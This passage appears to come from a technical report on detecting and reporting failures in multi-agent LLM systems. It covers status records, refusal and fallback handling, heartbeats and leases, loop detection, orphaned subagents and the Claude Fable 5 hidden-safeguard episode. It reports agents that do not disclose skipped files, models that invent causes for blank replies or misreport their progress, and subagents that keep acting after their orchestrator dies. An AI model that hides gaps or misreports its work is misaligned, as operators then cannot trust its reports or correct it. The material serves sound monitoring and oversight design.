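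Anthropic's newer models also have safety classifiers, separate programs that can block a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with the HTTP success code 200. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
HTTP 200
{"content": [],
 "stop_reason": "refusal",
 "stop_details": {"category": "cyber",
                  "explanation": "This request was declined because ..."}}
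```

A client that checks only the HTTP code will treat a model's refusal as a successful call with no text. The model can also refuse after writing part of its answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial output, but a client that ignores the stop reason will pass it on as a complete answer.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), changes this response's stop reason from `refusal` to `content_filter` and keeps the category in a separate field, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. By default, the test then goes on to scoring, where a refusal typically gets a zero. That zero is identical to the score of a model that tried the task and failed, so someone who reads only the scores could conclude that the model lacks a skill when a classifier had blocked the request.

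Developers can avoid this with the `fail_on_refusal` option, which raises an error that names the model and the refusal category. However, UK AISI warns that some agent programs catch every exception around their model calls and would suppress this one too. When the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, Inspect fails the test regardless of how the agent's program handles the error. With the option on, the first refusal stops the entire evaluation unless the developer changes another setting.

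### Fields of a status record

A status record can hold the facts that a state leaves out. It can travel inside an MCP result or an A2A output, so it doesn't need a new protocol. For the third subagent, after one retry of each blank contract, it might look like this:

```
{"task":        "batch 3, contracts 101-150",
 "state":       "ended",
 "reason":      {"code": "no_text_returned",
                 "text": "The store returned no text for 12 contracts
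                          that the register lists. Cause unknown."},
 "retry_may_help": false,
 "covered":     [101, 102, 104, ... 150],
 "not_covered": [103, 108, 112, 115, 119, 122,
                 127, 131, 134, 140, 146, 149],
 "side_effects": ["marked 38 contracts as checked in the store"],
 "evidence":    {"tool_calls": "311-372"},
 "next_action": {"who": "operator",
                 "what": "Check that the store can read these 12 files"}}
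```

The state is "ended", which means only that the subagent has stopped working. Code can then determine whether the batch is complete by checking that `not_covered` is empty, so the subagent cannot choose the word "completed" itself.

The two coverage fields list contract numbers because a count such as "38 of 50" would not show which 12 contracts to reassign to another subagent. The harness should fill in these lists from its record of valid replies rather than leave this to the model, because agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests seldom disclosed the files they had skipped. A valid reply proves only that the text arrived, so a contract listed as covered may not have been carefully reviewed.

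A failure report needs a separate field for whether a retry may help, because the same failure reason can be temporary or permanent. For example, a store may return no text because it is restarting or because a file is damaged. The A2A specification recommends that servers use error codes that distinguish temporary from permanent failures, and it allows servers to suggest when to retry.

A retry is also safe only if repeating the work does no harm. Marking a contract as "checked" twice has the same effect as marking it once, which programmers call idempotence, but if an agent sends a supplier the same letter twice, the supplier gets two letters. Under the A2A Protocol, agents may use message IDs to detect duplicates but don't have to, so an orchestrator that resends a request after losing the reply might start the same work twice. The orchestrator can use the side-effects field to see what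 has already happened.

The evidence field refers to 62 tool calls (50 original requests and 12 retries). It should not include the model's reasoning, which is weak evidence, and requesting it can itself cause a failure. Anthropic lists a "reasoning" or "trace" field in structured output among the common causes of a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`. It suggests asking instead for a summary of the actions taken or the evidence behind a result.

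Sometimes a server withholds the cause on purpose. The A2A specification advises servers not to distinguish between a task that does not exist and one that the client may not see, because the difference could reveal that a confidential item exists. A document store might follow the same policy. "Cause unknown" is then the most precise reason the subagent can honestly give. The operator is the right person to act next, because they have the register and can check access rights.

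### Combining four records

The orchestrator could combine the four records by adding up their coverage counts, but it would miss any contract that it never assigned. If it had given the fourth subagent contracts 152 to 200 by mistake, every record could be correct and contract 151 would appear in none of them. A safer method starts from the operator's original list $A$ and removes every contract that appears in one of the covered lists $C_1$ to $C_4$:

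$$U=A\setminus(C_1\cup C_2\cup C_3\cup C_4).$$

The remainder $U$ is the set of contracts that nobody covered. It includes contract 151 in the example. It also includes all 50 contracts of a subagent that crashed and left no record, because the missing record removes nothing from the list. With the original assignment, and with the other three batches complete, $U$ contains the 12 blank contracts. Code can then put the following lines at the top of the final report, before any text that the orchestrator writes:

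```
Contracts on your list   200
Reviewed                 188
Not reviewed              12   103, 108, 112, 115, 119, 122,
                               127, 131, 134, 140, 146, 149
Reason                   The store returned no text. Cause unknown.
Next action              Check that the store can read these 12 files.
```

A single overall state would be much less useful. The orchestrator would hide the gap if it called the run complete because three of four batches were complete. Calling the run incomplete whenever any batch had a gap would be accurate but uninformative in large systems. If each subagent independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving something out, the chance of at least one gap among $n$ subagents is $1-0.95^n$, or about 19 per cent for four and 92 per cent for 50. An operator who sees "incomplete" after nine runs in ten will soon ignore it, so the record has to show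 how large the gap is and which items it affects.

The gap also changes what the orchestrator can conclude. Suppose the subagents found nine contracts that allow a price rise without notice. If their reviews are correct, those nine findings stand, whatever the other 12 contracts contain. The total is less certain. If $k$ is the number found and $K$ the true number, then

$$k\le K\le k+|U|,$$

so between 9 and 21 of the 200 contracts contain such a clause. A claim about every contract fares worst. Had the subagents found no such clause at all, the orchestrator could say so only of the 188 contracts they read. It should therefore attach the gap to any total or general claim, even if it has already listed the unread contracts elsewhere.

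Comparing failure reasons across batches can also help identify the cause. A subagent that gets 12 blank replies can't tell whether the store is failing or its own list of contract numbers is wrong. If all four subagents report blanks that began in the same minute, the store is the more likely cause.

### From a reason to a recovery

The orchestrator now has to decide what to do about the 12 contracts. In the self-healing orchestrator of Suresh Babu and Agrawal, this decision depends on the separation of the observable signal from the failure class that the orchestrator infers. They write the chosen recovery as

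$$R_t=\pi(S_t,x_t,C_t,B_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the signal at step $t$, $C_t$ the inferred class, $S_t$ the state of the run and $B_t$ the remaining budget. The function $\pi$ is a fixed set of rules. This table condenses their mapping.

| Inferred class | Typical signal | Response | When to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unavailable | Timeout, rate limit | Retry after a pause, or reroute to an equivalent tool | No substitute works |
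| Bad arguments | Wrong type, missing field | Repair the call and retry | The tool keeps rejecting it |
| Incomplete output | Blank or partial reply | Request a corrected reply, or reroute | The output is still invalid |
| Wrong tool | Irrelevant output | Reroute to another tool | Repeated wrong choices |
| Stale context | Outdated documents | Fetch again, or reroute to another source | The evidence is still outdated |
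| Contradictory evidence | Two sources disagree | Check an independent source, or ask for clarification | The budget runs out |
| Unsupported answer | A checking program rejects it | Find more evidence and write it again | The check still fails |
| Loop | Repeated actions, no progress | Stop the loop, then replan or ask for help | The budget runs out |

The budget limits retries, new plans, tool substitutions, switches to another model, time and cost. Both failed and successful recoveries count against it. The orchestrator first tries local repairs that use little of the budget, and makes a new plan only if those aren't enough. When the budget runs out, the orchestrator checks whether it is safe to return a partial answer. If so, it returns one with a notice of what is missing. Otherwise, it stops or escalates to another model or a person.

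Twelve blank replies fall under "incomplete output". The orchestrator might retry each contract once, then look for the text with another tool, and finally report any it can't find as missing. If it finds the texts in an archive, it must also record that substitution.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested these rules on 100 synthetic tasks, such as looking up orders, comparing documents and calculating totals. The tools were local programs with known correct answers, and the main experiments used no live language model. At each eligible tool call, a fault occurred with a set probability between 0 and 0.5. The faults were timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed replies, changed data formats, partial replies, stale documents and contradictory evidence. In a separate experiment, the tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible data with no sign of an error.

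| Method | Success, all runs | Success, fault probability 0.4–0.5 | Silent failures, plausible wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 15.2% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 14.6% |
| Reasoning and acting in a loop | 94.1% | 85.7% | 13.2% |
| New plan after each failure | 93.8% | 85.2% | 15.5% |
| Recovery matched to the class | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% |

When faults were rare, with probabilities up to 0.3, plain retrying succeeded in 98.4 per cent of runs, against 99.6 per cent for matched recovery. Matched recovery led by almost nine percentage points with a single attempt, but by less than one point with five. Reason codes are therefore most useful when faults are common or each attempt uses a lot of resources.

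Among runs with at least one fault, matched recovery improved most on plain retrying for problems that repeating a request tends not to fix. It raised the success rate from 59.0 to 89.7 per cent for partial replies and from 73.1 to 100 per cent for stale documents. The gain was smaller for unavailable tools, from 64.4 to 75.3 per cent.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without the classifier, which infers the failure class, success fell from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent. That drop understates the classifier's effect, because many runs had no fault to recover from. The paper defines the recovery rate as a share of detected failures, but its figures for this experiment are consistent only if they are shares of all runs. On that reading, 33 per cent of runs needed a recovery. The full system recovered about 98 per cent of those, and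 the version without the classifier about 87 per cent.

### How far the experiments carry over

The zero in the last column of the table is weak evidence of how the orchestrator would perform in real work. The program that checked the answers used the benchmark's success criteria, so it could recognise wrong answers in a way that no checker in a contract review could. Without this program, the same orchestrator returned plausible wrong answers in 17.6 per cent of runs, the highest rate of any method.

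That figure doesn't show that targeted recovery made things worse, because chance could account for differences of a few points in this experiment. The methods without the checker recovered from none of these faults, so they should have performed alike, but their success rates ranged from 82.4 to 86.8 per cent. The random seed for each fault depended partly on the method, so the methods did not face identical faults. The main result is more secure, because matched recovery also led at every budget and for every type of fault.

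A larger problem is that Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the recovery rules. They acknowledge that the tasks may suit their own policy. The orchestrator also had a rule for every class of fault in the main benchmark, so the experiments don't test how it handles a failure it has no rule for.

They also ran a smaller test with a live model, which chose the tools, wrote the arguments and composed the answers. All three methods in that test succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so the test shows that the system works with a live model but not that reason codes improve the results. Adding the checker raised the success rate from 96.7 to 100 per cent, a difference of one run in 30.

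### Failures without a code

The mapping has no class for a missing permission or a refusal, although an orchestrator is likely to encounter both. If it has to choose from the eight classes, it may file a permission problem under "tool unavailable" and keep retrying, even though only a person can grant access. The main objection to fixed codes is that nobody can list every failure in advance, and a code that almost fits may be worse than none because the orchestrator will act on it. Any of the six explanations that Wu rejected for the blocked backup could have been a plausible code in a status record.

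Designers usually pair a failure code with free text. An A2A error has a machine-readable code, a message for people and optional details. Anthropic's refusals have a category and an explanation, and both are empty when the refusal fits no named category. Anthropic describes this empty value as normal and permanent, so developers have to plan for refusals without a category. It also tells them to display the explanation but not to parse it, because the wording may change.

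Free text is more useful to a language-model orchestrator than it was to FIPA's agents, because a model can act on a reason that no programmer anticipated. But a model that has to explain a blank reply may invent a cause, so the harness should attach the tool's original message verbatim and keep the subagent's interpretation in a separate field. Code should pass on both unchanged, or the explanation could lose its meaning, as the 502 error did in Wu's system.

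A list of failure codes also stays useful longer if the codes describe the response a failure needs rather than its cause. Failures can have any number of causes, but an orchestrator can respond in only a few ways: try again, take another route, ask someone or stop. A new kind of failure will usually need one of these responses. If it is unclear which, the record can use the code `unknown` and leave the affected items in `not_covered`, and the operator can decide what to do.

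The label `unknown` can become a catch-all, so someone has to read the records marked `unknown` from time to time and add a code when the same explanation keeps turning up. Older software will not recognise the new code, so it should treat any unrecognised value as `unknown`, never as success.

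## Detecting agents that stall, loop or never start

A status record reaches the orchestrator only if the subagent or its harness is still running. If the third subagent's machine loses power after 20 contracts, the subagent can't report that it has stopped. The orchestrator would find the gap when it compares the covered contracts with the operator's list, but only after it stops waiting for the third record. Some other component must therefore track when each message is due and act if it doesn't arrive.

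### Heartbeats, deadlines and leases

The simplest method is a deadline. The orchestrator records when it started the batch and treats the batch as failed if no result arrives within, say, two hours. If the subagent crashes in the first minute, the orchestrator waits almost two hours to find out. Heartbeats shorten the wait. The harness around the subagent sends a short message every few seconds, and the orchestrator suspects a crash when several in a row are missing. Hazelcast's *Failure Detector Configuration*, a guide to a distributed data store, gives an example with a heartbeat every 5 seconds and 120 seconds of allowed silence.

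Temporal, a system that runs long tasks on many machines, has four separate time limits, which would apply to the third batch as follows.

| Limit | What it measures | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-to-start | Time in the queue | No machine ever picks up the batch |
| Heartbeat | Gap between two heartbeats | The machine crashes partway through |
| Start-to-close | Length of one attempt | The attempt never ends |
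| Schedule-to-close | Total time, including retries | The batch keeps failing and restarting |

Temporal recommends always limiting how long an attempt can run, but long tasks also need a heartbeat limit. Without one, Cadence, a related system, doesn't detect a crash until the attempt's time limit expires.

A lease also settles who may do the work. It gives a subagent the right to a task for a limited time, and the right lapses unless the harness renews it:

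```
  0 s   Subagent A takes batch 3 under lease 7, valid until 60 s
 20 s   A's harness renews lease 7 until 80 s
 40 s   A's harness renews lease 7 until 100 s
 45 s   A's machine loses its network connection
100 s   Lease 7 expires; subagent B takes batch 3 under lease 8
130 s   A reconnects and tries to mark contract 117 as checked
        The store rejects the request because lease 7 has expired
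```

The store has to check the lease number, or both subagents could change the same records. Temporal offers part of this protection. According to *Activity don’t have retry and task is failed inside heartbeat period*, a thread on its user forum, a timeout does not stop the worker, but the server rejects the worker's late result. This keeps duplicates out of the results but can't recall a letter the worker has already sent.

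### Why a slow agent looks like a dead one

Subagent A had not crashed, but the orchestrator couldn't tell. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) traces well-known impossibility results to the difficulty of telling whether a process has crashed in an asynchronous system, which has no upper limit on how long a message or processing step may take.

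An orchestrator can't reliably tell a crashed subagent from a slow one by how long it has been silent. Suppose $T$ seconds have passed since the last message, and the subagent has either crashed or is about to send its next message a second from now. The orchestrator has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must give the same verdict. A rule that declares a crash is wrong if the subagent is only slow, while one that never does so, however large $T$ becomes, misses a real crash. Calls to language models come close to this situation, because a long answer or a queue at the provider can delay a healthy call by minutes.

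Chandra and Toueg therefore allowed failure detectors to make mistakes, and described them by two properties. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every process (running program) that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still running. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

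The weakest detectors they considered can be wrong infinitely often. From some point on, at least one working process must permanently suspect each crashed process, and there must be at least one working process that no working process suspects. This is enough for the processes to agree on a common decision if a majority keep working. A practical version uses heartbeats and lengthens the timeout for a process each time a late heartbeat shows that the process was wrongly suspected.

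If the detector doesn't meet even this standard, Chandra and Toueg's algorithms may stop making progress, but they never produce conflicting decisions. The contract review can be designed the same way. If the orchestrator wrongly suspects the third subagent and reassigns its batch, two subagents may read the same contracts, but the combined list counts each contract once. The mistake wastes time and money but doesn't corrupt the report. Isis, an older system that Chandra and Toueg mention, forces a wrongly suspected process to crash, which makes the suspicion true.

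### The cost of a fixed timeout

If 1 per cent of healthy model calls take longer than the timeout, a run of 2,000 calls produces about $2{,}000\times0.01=20$ false alarms. To reduce that to about one, the operator would need a timeout that only 0.05 per cent of healthy calls exceed, and would have to measure thousands of calls to find it. A longer timeout also means that real failures take longer to detect.

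The harness could retry once and raise an alarm only if the second call is also slow. If delays were independent, this would reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.2. But an overloaded provider slows many calls at once, so the second call is more likely to be slow when the first one was.

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the documentation for one implementation, gives the formula as

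$$\varphi(t)=-\log_{10}\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the time since the last heartbeat and $F(t)$ is the probability that a heartbeat arrives within that time. The expression in brackets is therefore the probability that a healthy process's heartbeat would still arrive later. Akka, a related toolkit, models the gaps with a normal distribution and estimates its mean and standard deviation from earlier heartbeats.

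Suppose the third subagent's heartbeats have arrived 10 seconds apart on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A silence of 16 seconds is three standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a heartbeat arriving even later is about 0.00135, so $\varphi\approx2.87$. If the standard deviation had been 4 seconds, the same silence would give $\varphi\approx1.18$. The detector therefore tolerates longer delays on an irregular connection without anyone changing its settings.

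A threshold of 3 corresponds to one false alarm in 1,000 healthy gaps. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, that is about nine false alarms a day for each subagent. A threshold of 6 would reduce this to about one every four months and, under the normal distribution, would delay detection by only about three seconds. But real delays often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual false-alarm rate could be much higher. For the same reason, the formula is a poor fit for the duration of model calls, a few of which may take many times the average.

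If one healthy call in 1,000 reaches $\varphi=3$ and only one call in 10,000 hangs, about ten of every eleven alarms at that threshold are false. A value of $\varphi=3$ therefore does not mean there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the subagent is dead.

### Alive without progress

A heartbeat usually comes from the harness, which can keep sending it while a model call hangs or the model repeats the same useless search. The heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is running, as with the heartbeat module in the gray failures that Huang and colleagues describe. To detect a stall, the orchestrator also needs a measure of the agent's progress.

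In the contract review, the best measure is the time since the harness last added a contract to the covered list. For research tasks, *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) records new sources and newly extracted evidence, and treats repeated steps that add little of either as a sign of stagnation. This measure doesn't show whether the evidence is correct, and an agent can keep producing new files that nobody needs.

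Repeated actions are another sign. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that has the same arguments as an earlier call and returns the same observation. A repeated call that returns something new, such as rereading a file that has changed, doesn't count. An agent that checks on a long job and gets "still running" each time would trigger the rule, although it is right to wait. The rule would miss a subagent that requests 12 different contracts and gets 12 blank replies, because the arguments differ each time, but the count of covered contracts would reveal the problem.

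Such rules take little compute. The coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each call's tool name and arguments to a short code and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions, after which the harness asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop. In an unattended run, the agent could stall while waiting for a reply, so the question needs a deadline and a default answer.

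Magentic-One, a 2024 system from Microsoft, used its orchestrator to detect stalls and loops. At every step, the orchestrator answered five questions: whether the task was complete, whether the team was repeating itself, whether it was making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). A loop or a lack of progress raised a stall counter. Once the counter exceeded 2, the orchestrator considered what had gone wrong, revised its plan and cleared the agents' contexts.

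Performance on a set of general assistant tasks fell by 31 per cent when Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with a simpler one. The simpler version also lacked planning and explicit instructions, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the counter. The counter changes only when the orchestrator takes another step, so it can freeze and miss the stall if a subagent never returns.

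An agent's own report of its progress is a weak substitute for an outside measure. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the current stage and compared the tags with the state of the environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag in at least 87 per cent of cases before acting and after finishing, but in only 6 to 12 per cent while the work was under way. Most of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left, so a stall detector that relied on them would flag working agents as stalled. After Wang and colleagues removed formatting that their strict parser had rejected, the newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in mid-task but only 48 per cent of the time at completion.

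### What happens when agents loop

Loops are more likely in long runs because the harness has to summarise the history to fit the context window. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, Chen and colleagues found loops in 29.0 per cent of a small model's runs when it had the full history and in 57.3 per cent when it had summaries. In a separate test, they removed the record of the latest completed call from 300 histories. The model repeated that call in 48.8 per cent of samples without the record and in 3.3 per cent with it.

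Loops still occurred in more than half of the runs when the summary kept a complete list of past actions. Blocking duplicate calls didn't stop the model from proposing them either. In 71.3 per cent of tasks it proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8 per cent without the block. A harness that blocks duplicate calls should therefore also count the attempts, and start a new plan or ask for help when the count gets too high.

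Across six models, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. Difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures, so this difference doesn't prove that loops cause failures. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence with a training method that taught each model to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the action it had repeated. For the small model, loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent of runs and the average number of steps from 15 to fewer than five, but success rose by less than a percentage point. For a larger model, success rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Loops wasted effort in both models, but avoiding them clearly helped only the larger one finish more tasks.

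### How well detectors work

A subagent that opens 50 contracts one after another makes the same kind of call 50 times and is working correctly. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish productive cycles like this from bad ones in 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which contained a bad cycle. For a detector of bad cycles, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad cycles it catches.

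| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of calls | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Both together | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The combined method caught about 49 bad cycles and raised about 30 false alarms. The comparison of outputs failed mainly on share prices, because a similarity measure can rate two different companies' price series as alike. George and colleagues reported results for the thresholds that worked best on these runs, so the detector would probably do worse on new runs.

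High precision can also be misleading. A monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) predicted a coding agent's failures with 85.9 per cent precision, but its lift was only 1.02. If lift means precision divided by the overall failure rate, about 84 per cent of the runs failed, and an alarm on every run would have been almost as precise. With a much stricter threshold on repeated actions, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic resets and a looser one for alerting a person.

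False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when failures are less common, as they are in most real systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that precision stays low when failures are rare, and suggests using a monitor to choose which runs a person reviews first. It also reports that failing runs tend to be longer, so a new detector should at least outperform a simple step count.

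Checking for a missing result can work better than looking for suspicious behaviour. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a completion check caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently given up, while monitors that looked for unusual steps caught only one of three fabrications. These numbers are tiny, but a missing result is easier to detect because the expected output is known in advance.

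### Step limits that don't stop a loop

Developers usually add a hard limit in case detection fails. LangGraph, a popular framework, stops after 25 steps by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). But a limit works only if it covers the whole loop. If a checking program restarts a subagent whenever it rejects the subagent's report, a limit of 25 steps per attempt won't prevent endless restarts.

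Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one project, a planner kept asking a model for a plan until the reply had the right format. The code discarded the format errors and set no maximum number of attempts, so a model that kept making the same mistake would run up costs indefinitely. They counted only loops visible in the code, so an agent that keeps rewording the same failed search can waste just as much money without appearing in their count.

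### Jobs that never start

A job that never starts sends no heartbeat and has no steps to count. Temporal's limit on queueing time would not have caught the unscheduled daily job in Wu's system, because the clock starts only when a task enters the queue.

The remedy is to compare the expected runs with the actual runs, just as the orchestrator compares the operator's list of contracts with the contracts covered.

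For example, suppose the operator wants a contract check every morning, an archive check every Monday and a price report on the first of each month. On Monday 1 June, a program could compare this list with the run records at noon:

| Expected run | Latest allowed start | Recorded start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract check | 07:15 | 07:02 | Started |
| Archive check | 08:15 | 08:51 | Started late |
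| Price report | 09:15 | None | Missing |

An operator can detect jobs that never start by comparing a list of expected runs with the run records. The operator should write this list when ordering the jobs, not copy it from the scheduler. If nobody scheduled a price report, for example, it would be missing from both the scheduler's list and the run records, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Each expected run also needs a deadline for its result, because a recorded start doesn't show that the job finished.

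The program that makes this comparison can also fail to start. To guard against this, it can send a message after each comparison to a service on another machine, which can alert the operator if a message is late. That service can fail too, but if the two use separate schedulers and alert channels, both would have to fail at the same time to hide a missing job.

### Subagents that outlive their orchestrator

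The orchestrator that watches the subagents can also crash. Its subagents may then keep calling tools and changing records with nothing left to receive their results. Programmers call such processes orphans. If the operator restarts the run, the new orchestrator may start a second set of subagents alongside the first.

A lease that the orchestrator has to renew can keep subagents from running indefinitely after the orchestrator crashes. Each subagent's harness checks the lease before every tool call. If the lease has expired, the harness saves the finished reviews and stops the subagent. With a 60-second lease, an orphaned subagent can start new calls for at most a minute after the last renewal, though a call already in progress may take longer to finish.

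The harness should also store each subagent's ID, assignment and lease outside the orchestrator's context. A restarted orchestrator can then collect the saved reviews, wait for the old leases to expire and assign only the remaining contracts.

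## Reporting substitutions and reduced service

Even a run that finishes every task may have a substitution to report. The contract review could involve six kinds of replacement.

| What changes | Example | What may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An older model reads some of the contracts | Findings that need careful reading |
| Provider | Another company hosts the same open-weight model | Accuracy, if the host uses different settings |
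| Tool | Text recognition software replaces a crashed PDF reader | Numbers and dates |
| Data source | An archive supplies last year's versions | Findings on amended contracts |
| Method | The subagent searches for "price" instead of reading | Clauses that mention only "fees" |
| Safeguard | The run continues without the filter that hides bank details | Confidentiality, even if every finding is right |

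Ordinary recovery code makes these changes easy to miss. It calls the requested model and, if the call fails, catches the error, calls another model and returns the answer. It usually discards the error, which it no longer needs. The answer has the normal format, and a dashboard that counts failed tasks shows none. A more reliable fallback makes the problem worse, because the operator has fewer failures to investigate. A log entry helps only if somebody reads it, and in Wu's system nobody noticed for five days that a component was running without its filters.

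### A model fallback step by step

Anthropic's API can switch to another model when a safety classifier declines a request. Developers must enable this by either naming up to three fallback models or letting Anthropic choose one for each type of refusal.

Suppose the third subagent runs on Claude Opus 5, and contract 117 is with a security firm and has an annex describing penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's network). *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Anthropic's apps, says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. The annex could therefore trigger a refusal even though nobody asked about security.

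The classifier stops the request with the stop reason `refusal` and the category `cyber`. The API then runs the same request on Claude Opus 4.8 and returns a single response, shortened here:

```
{"model": "claude-opus-4-8",
 "content": [
   {"type": "fallback",
    "from": {"model": "claude-opus-5"},
    "to":   {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
    "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "cyber"}},
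   {"type": "text", "text": "Contract 117 has no price clause."}],
 "stop_reason": "end_turn",
 "usage": {"iterations": [
   {"type": "message",          "model": "claude-opus-5"},
   {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-4-8"}]}}
```

When a fallback model answers, the final stop reason is `end_turn`, as for any finished message, so a harness that checks only for refusals will miss the switch. It has to read either the `model` field, which names the model that produced the answer, or the list of attempts under `usage`. A `fallback_message` entry alone doesn't prove that the fallback model answered, because that model can also decline. The stop reason is then `refusal`, so the harness needs to check both the entry and the stop reason.

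Only a classifier's refusal triggers this fallback. If Opus 5 is overloaded, the API returns an ordinary error. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded during a fallback, the API returns the original refusal and can suggest a model for a direct retry. Anthropic warns that fallbacks turn into refusals under heavy load unless developers allow for this in their rate limits.

A classifier can also intervene partway through an answer. If the harness is streaming the answer (receiving it piece by piece), the opening event has already named the requested model. The fallback model continues from the text so far, so a single finding may come from two models. A harness that records the model from the opening event will attribute the whole finding to Opus 5. The fallback block marks where the switch happened. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

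### How long a switch lasts

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but the later responses contain no fallback block because no model declined those requests.

If the third subagent reads its contracts in order in one conversation, Opus 4.8 could handle contracts 117 to 150. Eight of those are blank, so the substitute would review 26. A program that counts fallback blocks would find only one block. To find all 26 reviews, the harness has to read the list of attempts or the `model` field for every response. It can't assume the switch lasts the full hour, because the API may try the requested model again at any time.

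In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can choose to pause the conversation instead of switching, but pausing stalls an unattended run.

Subagents need their own fallback settings because the setting on the orchestrator's request doesn't apply to model calls that a tool makes. Without them, the orchestrator might recover from a refusal while its subagents don't. Batch processing, in which a developer submits many requests at once, has no server-side fallback, and a refused request comes back with the result type "succeeded".

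To find refusals that no other model answered, Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the counts differ. The harness should exclude from the fallback count any answers to requests that sticky routing sent directly to the fallback model. Otherwise, those answers could offset unanswered refusals and prevent the alarm.

The evaluation framework Inspect records which model was requested and which one responded for each generation, marks the switch in the transcript and counts the fallbacks for each test item, including those in subagents and scoring programs. Its viewer shows this count next to each item and can filter by it. UK AISI states that the API doesn't report why the first model declined when a fallback succeeds, but Anthropic's documentation shows the refusal category in the fallback block. One of these pages may be out of date,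 and some refusals have no category, so a record of a substitution has to allow for an unknown reason.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with a 319-page system card. Requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity or biology would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to handle requests differently if they were aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or AI chip design.

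In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead limit the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activity while it ran, or using a version with slightly altered weights.

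According to the original system card, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers while keeping the model's name the same, so a field for the serving model could not have revealed the change. This contradicts two news reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, an article for Fortune, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also describes quiet rerouting.

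Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened the answers to about three in ten of their requests, though the share would have been lower for heavy users. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that this could happen, but customers could not find out which of their answers had been affected.

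AI researchers objected within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the secrecy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or using it for public-interest research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Others, including Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. Howard argued that the leading company should stop using its own top model for frontier development and let everyone else use it.

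Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the change 11 June. Flagged requests in the apps now fall back to an Opus model with a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks them and returns a reason, and developers can add a fallback.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. It told Fortune that the safeguards also protect national security by preventing foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

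### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

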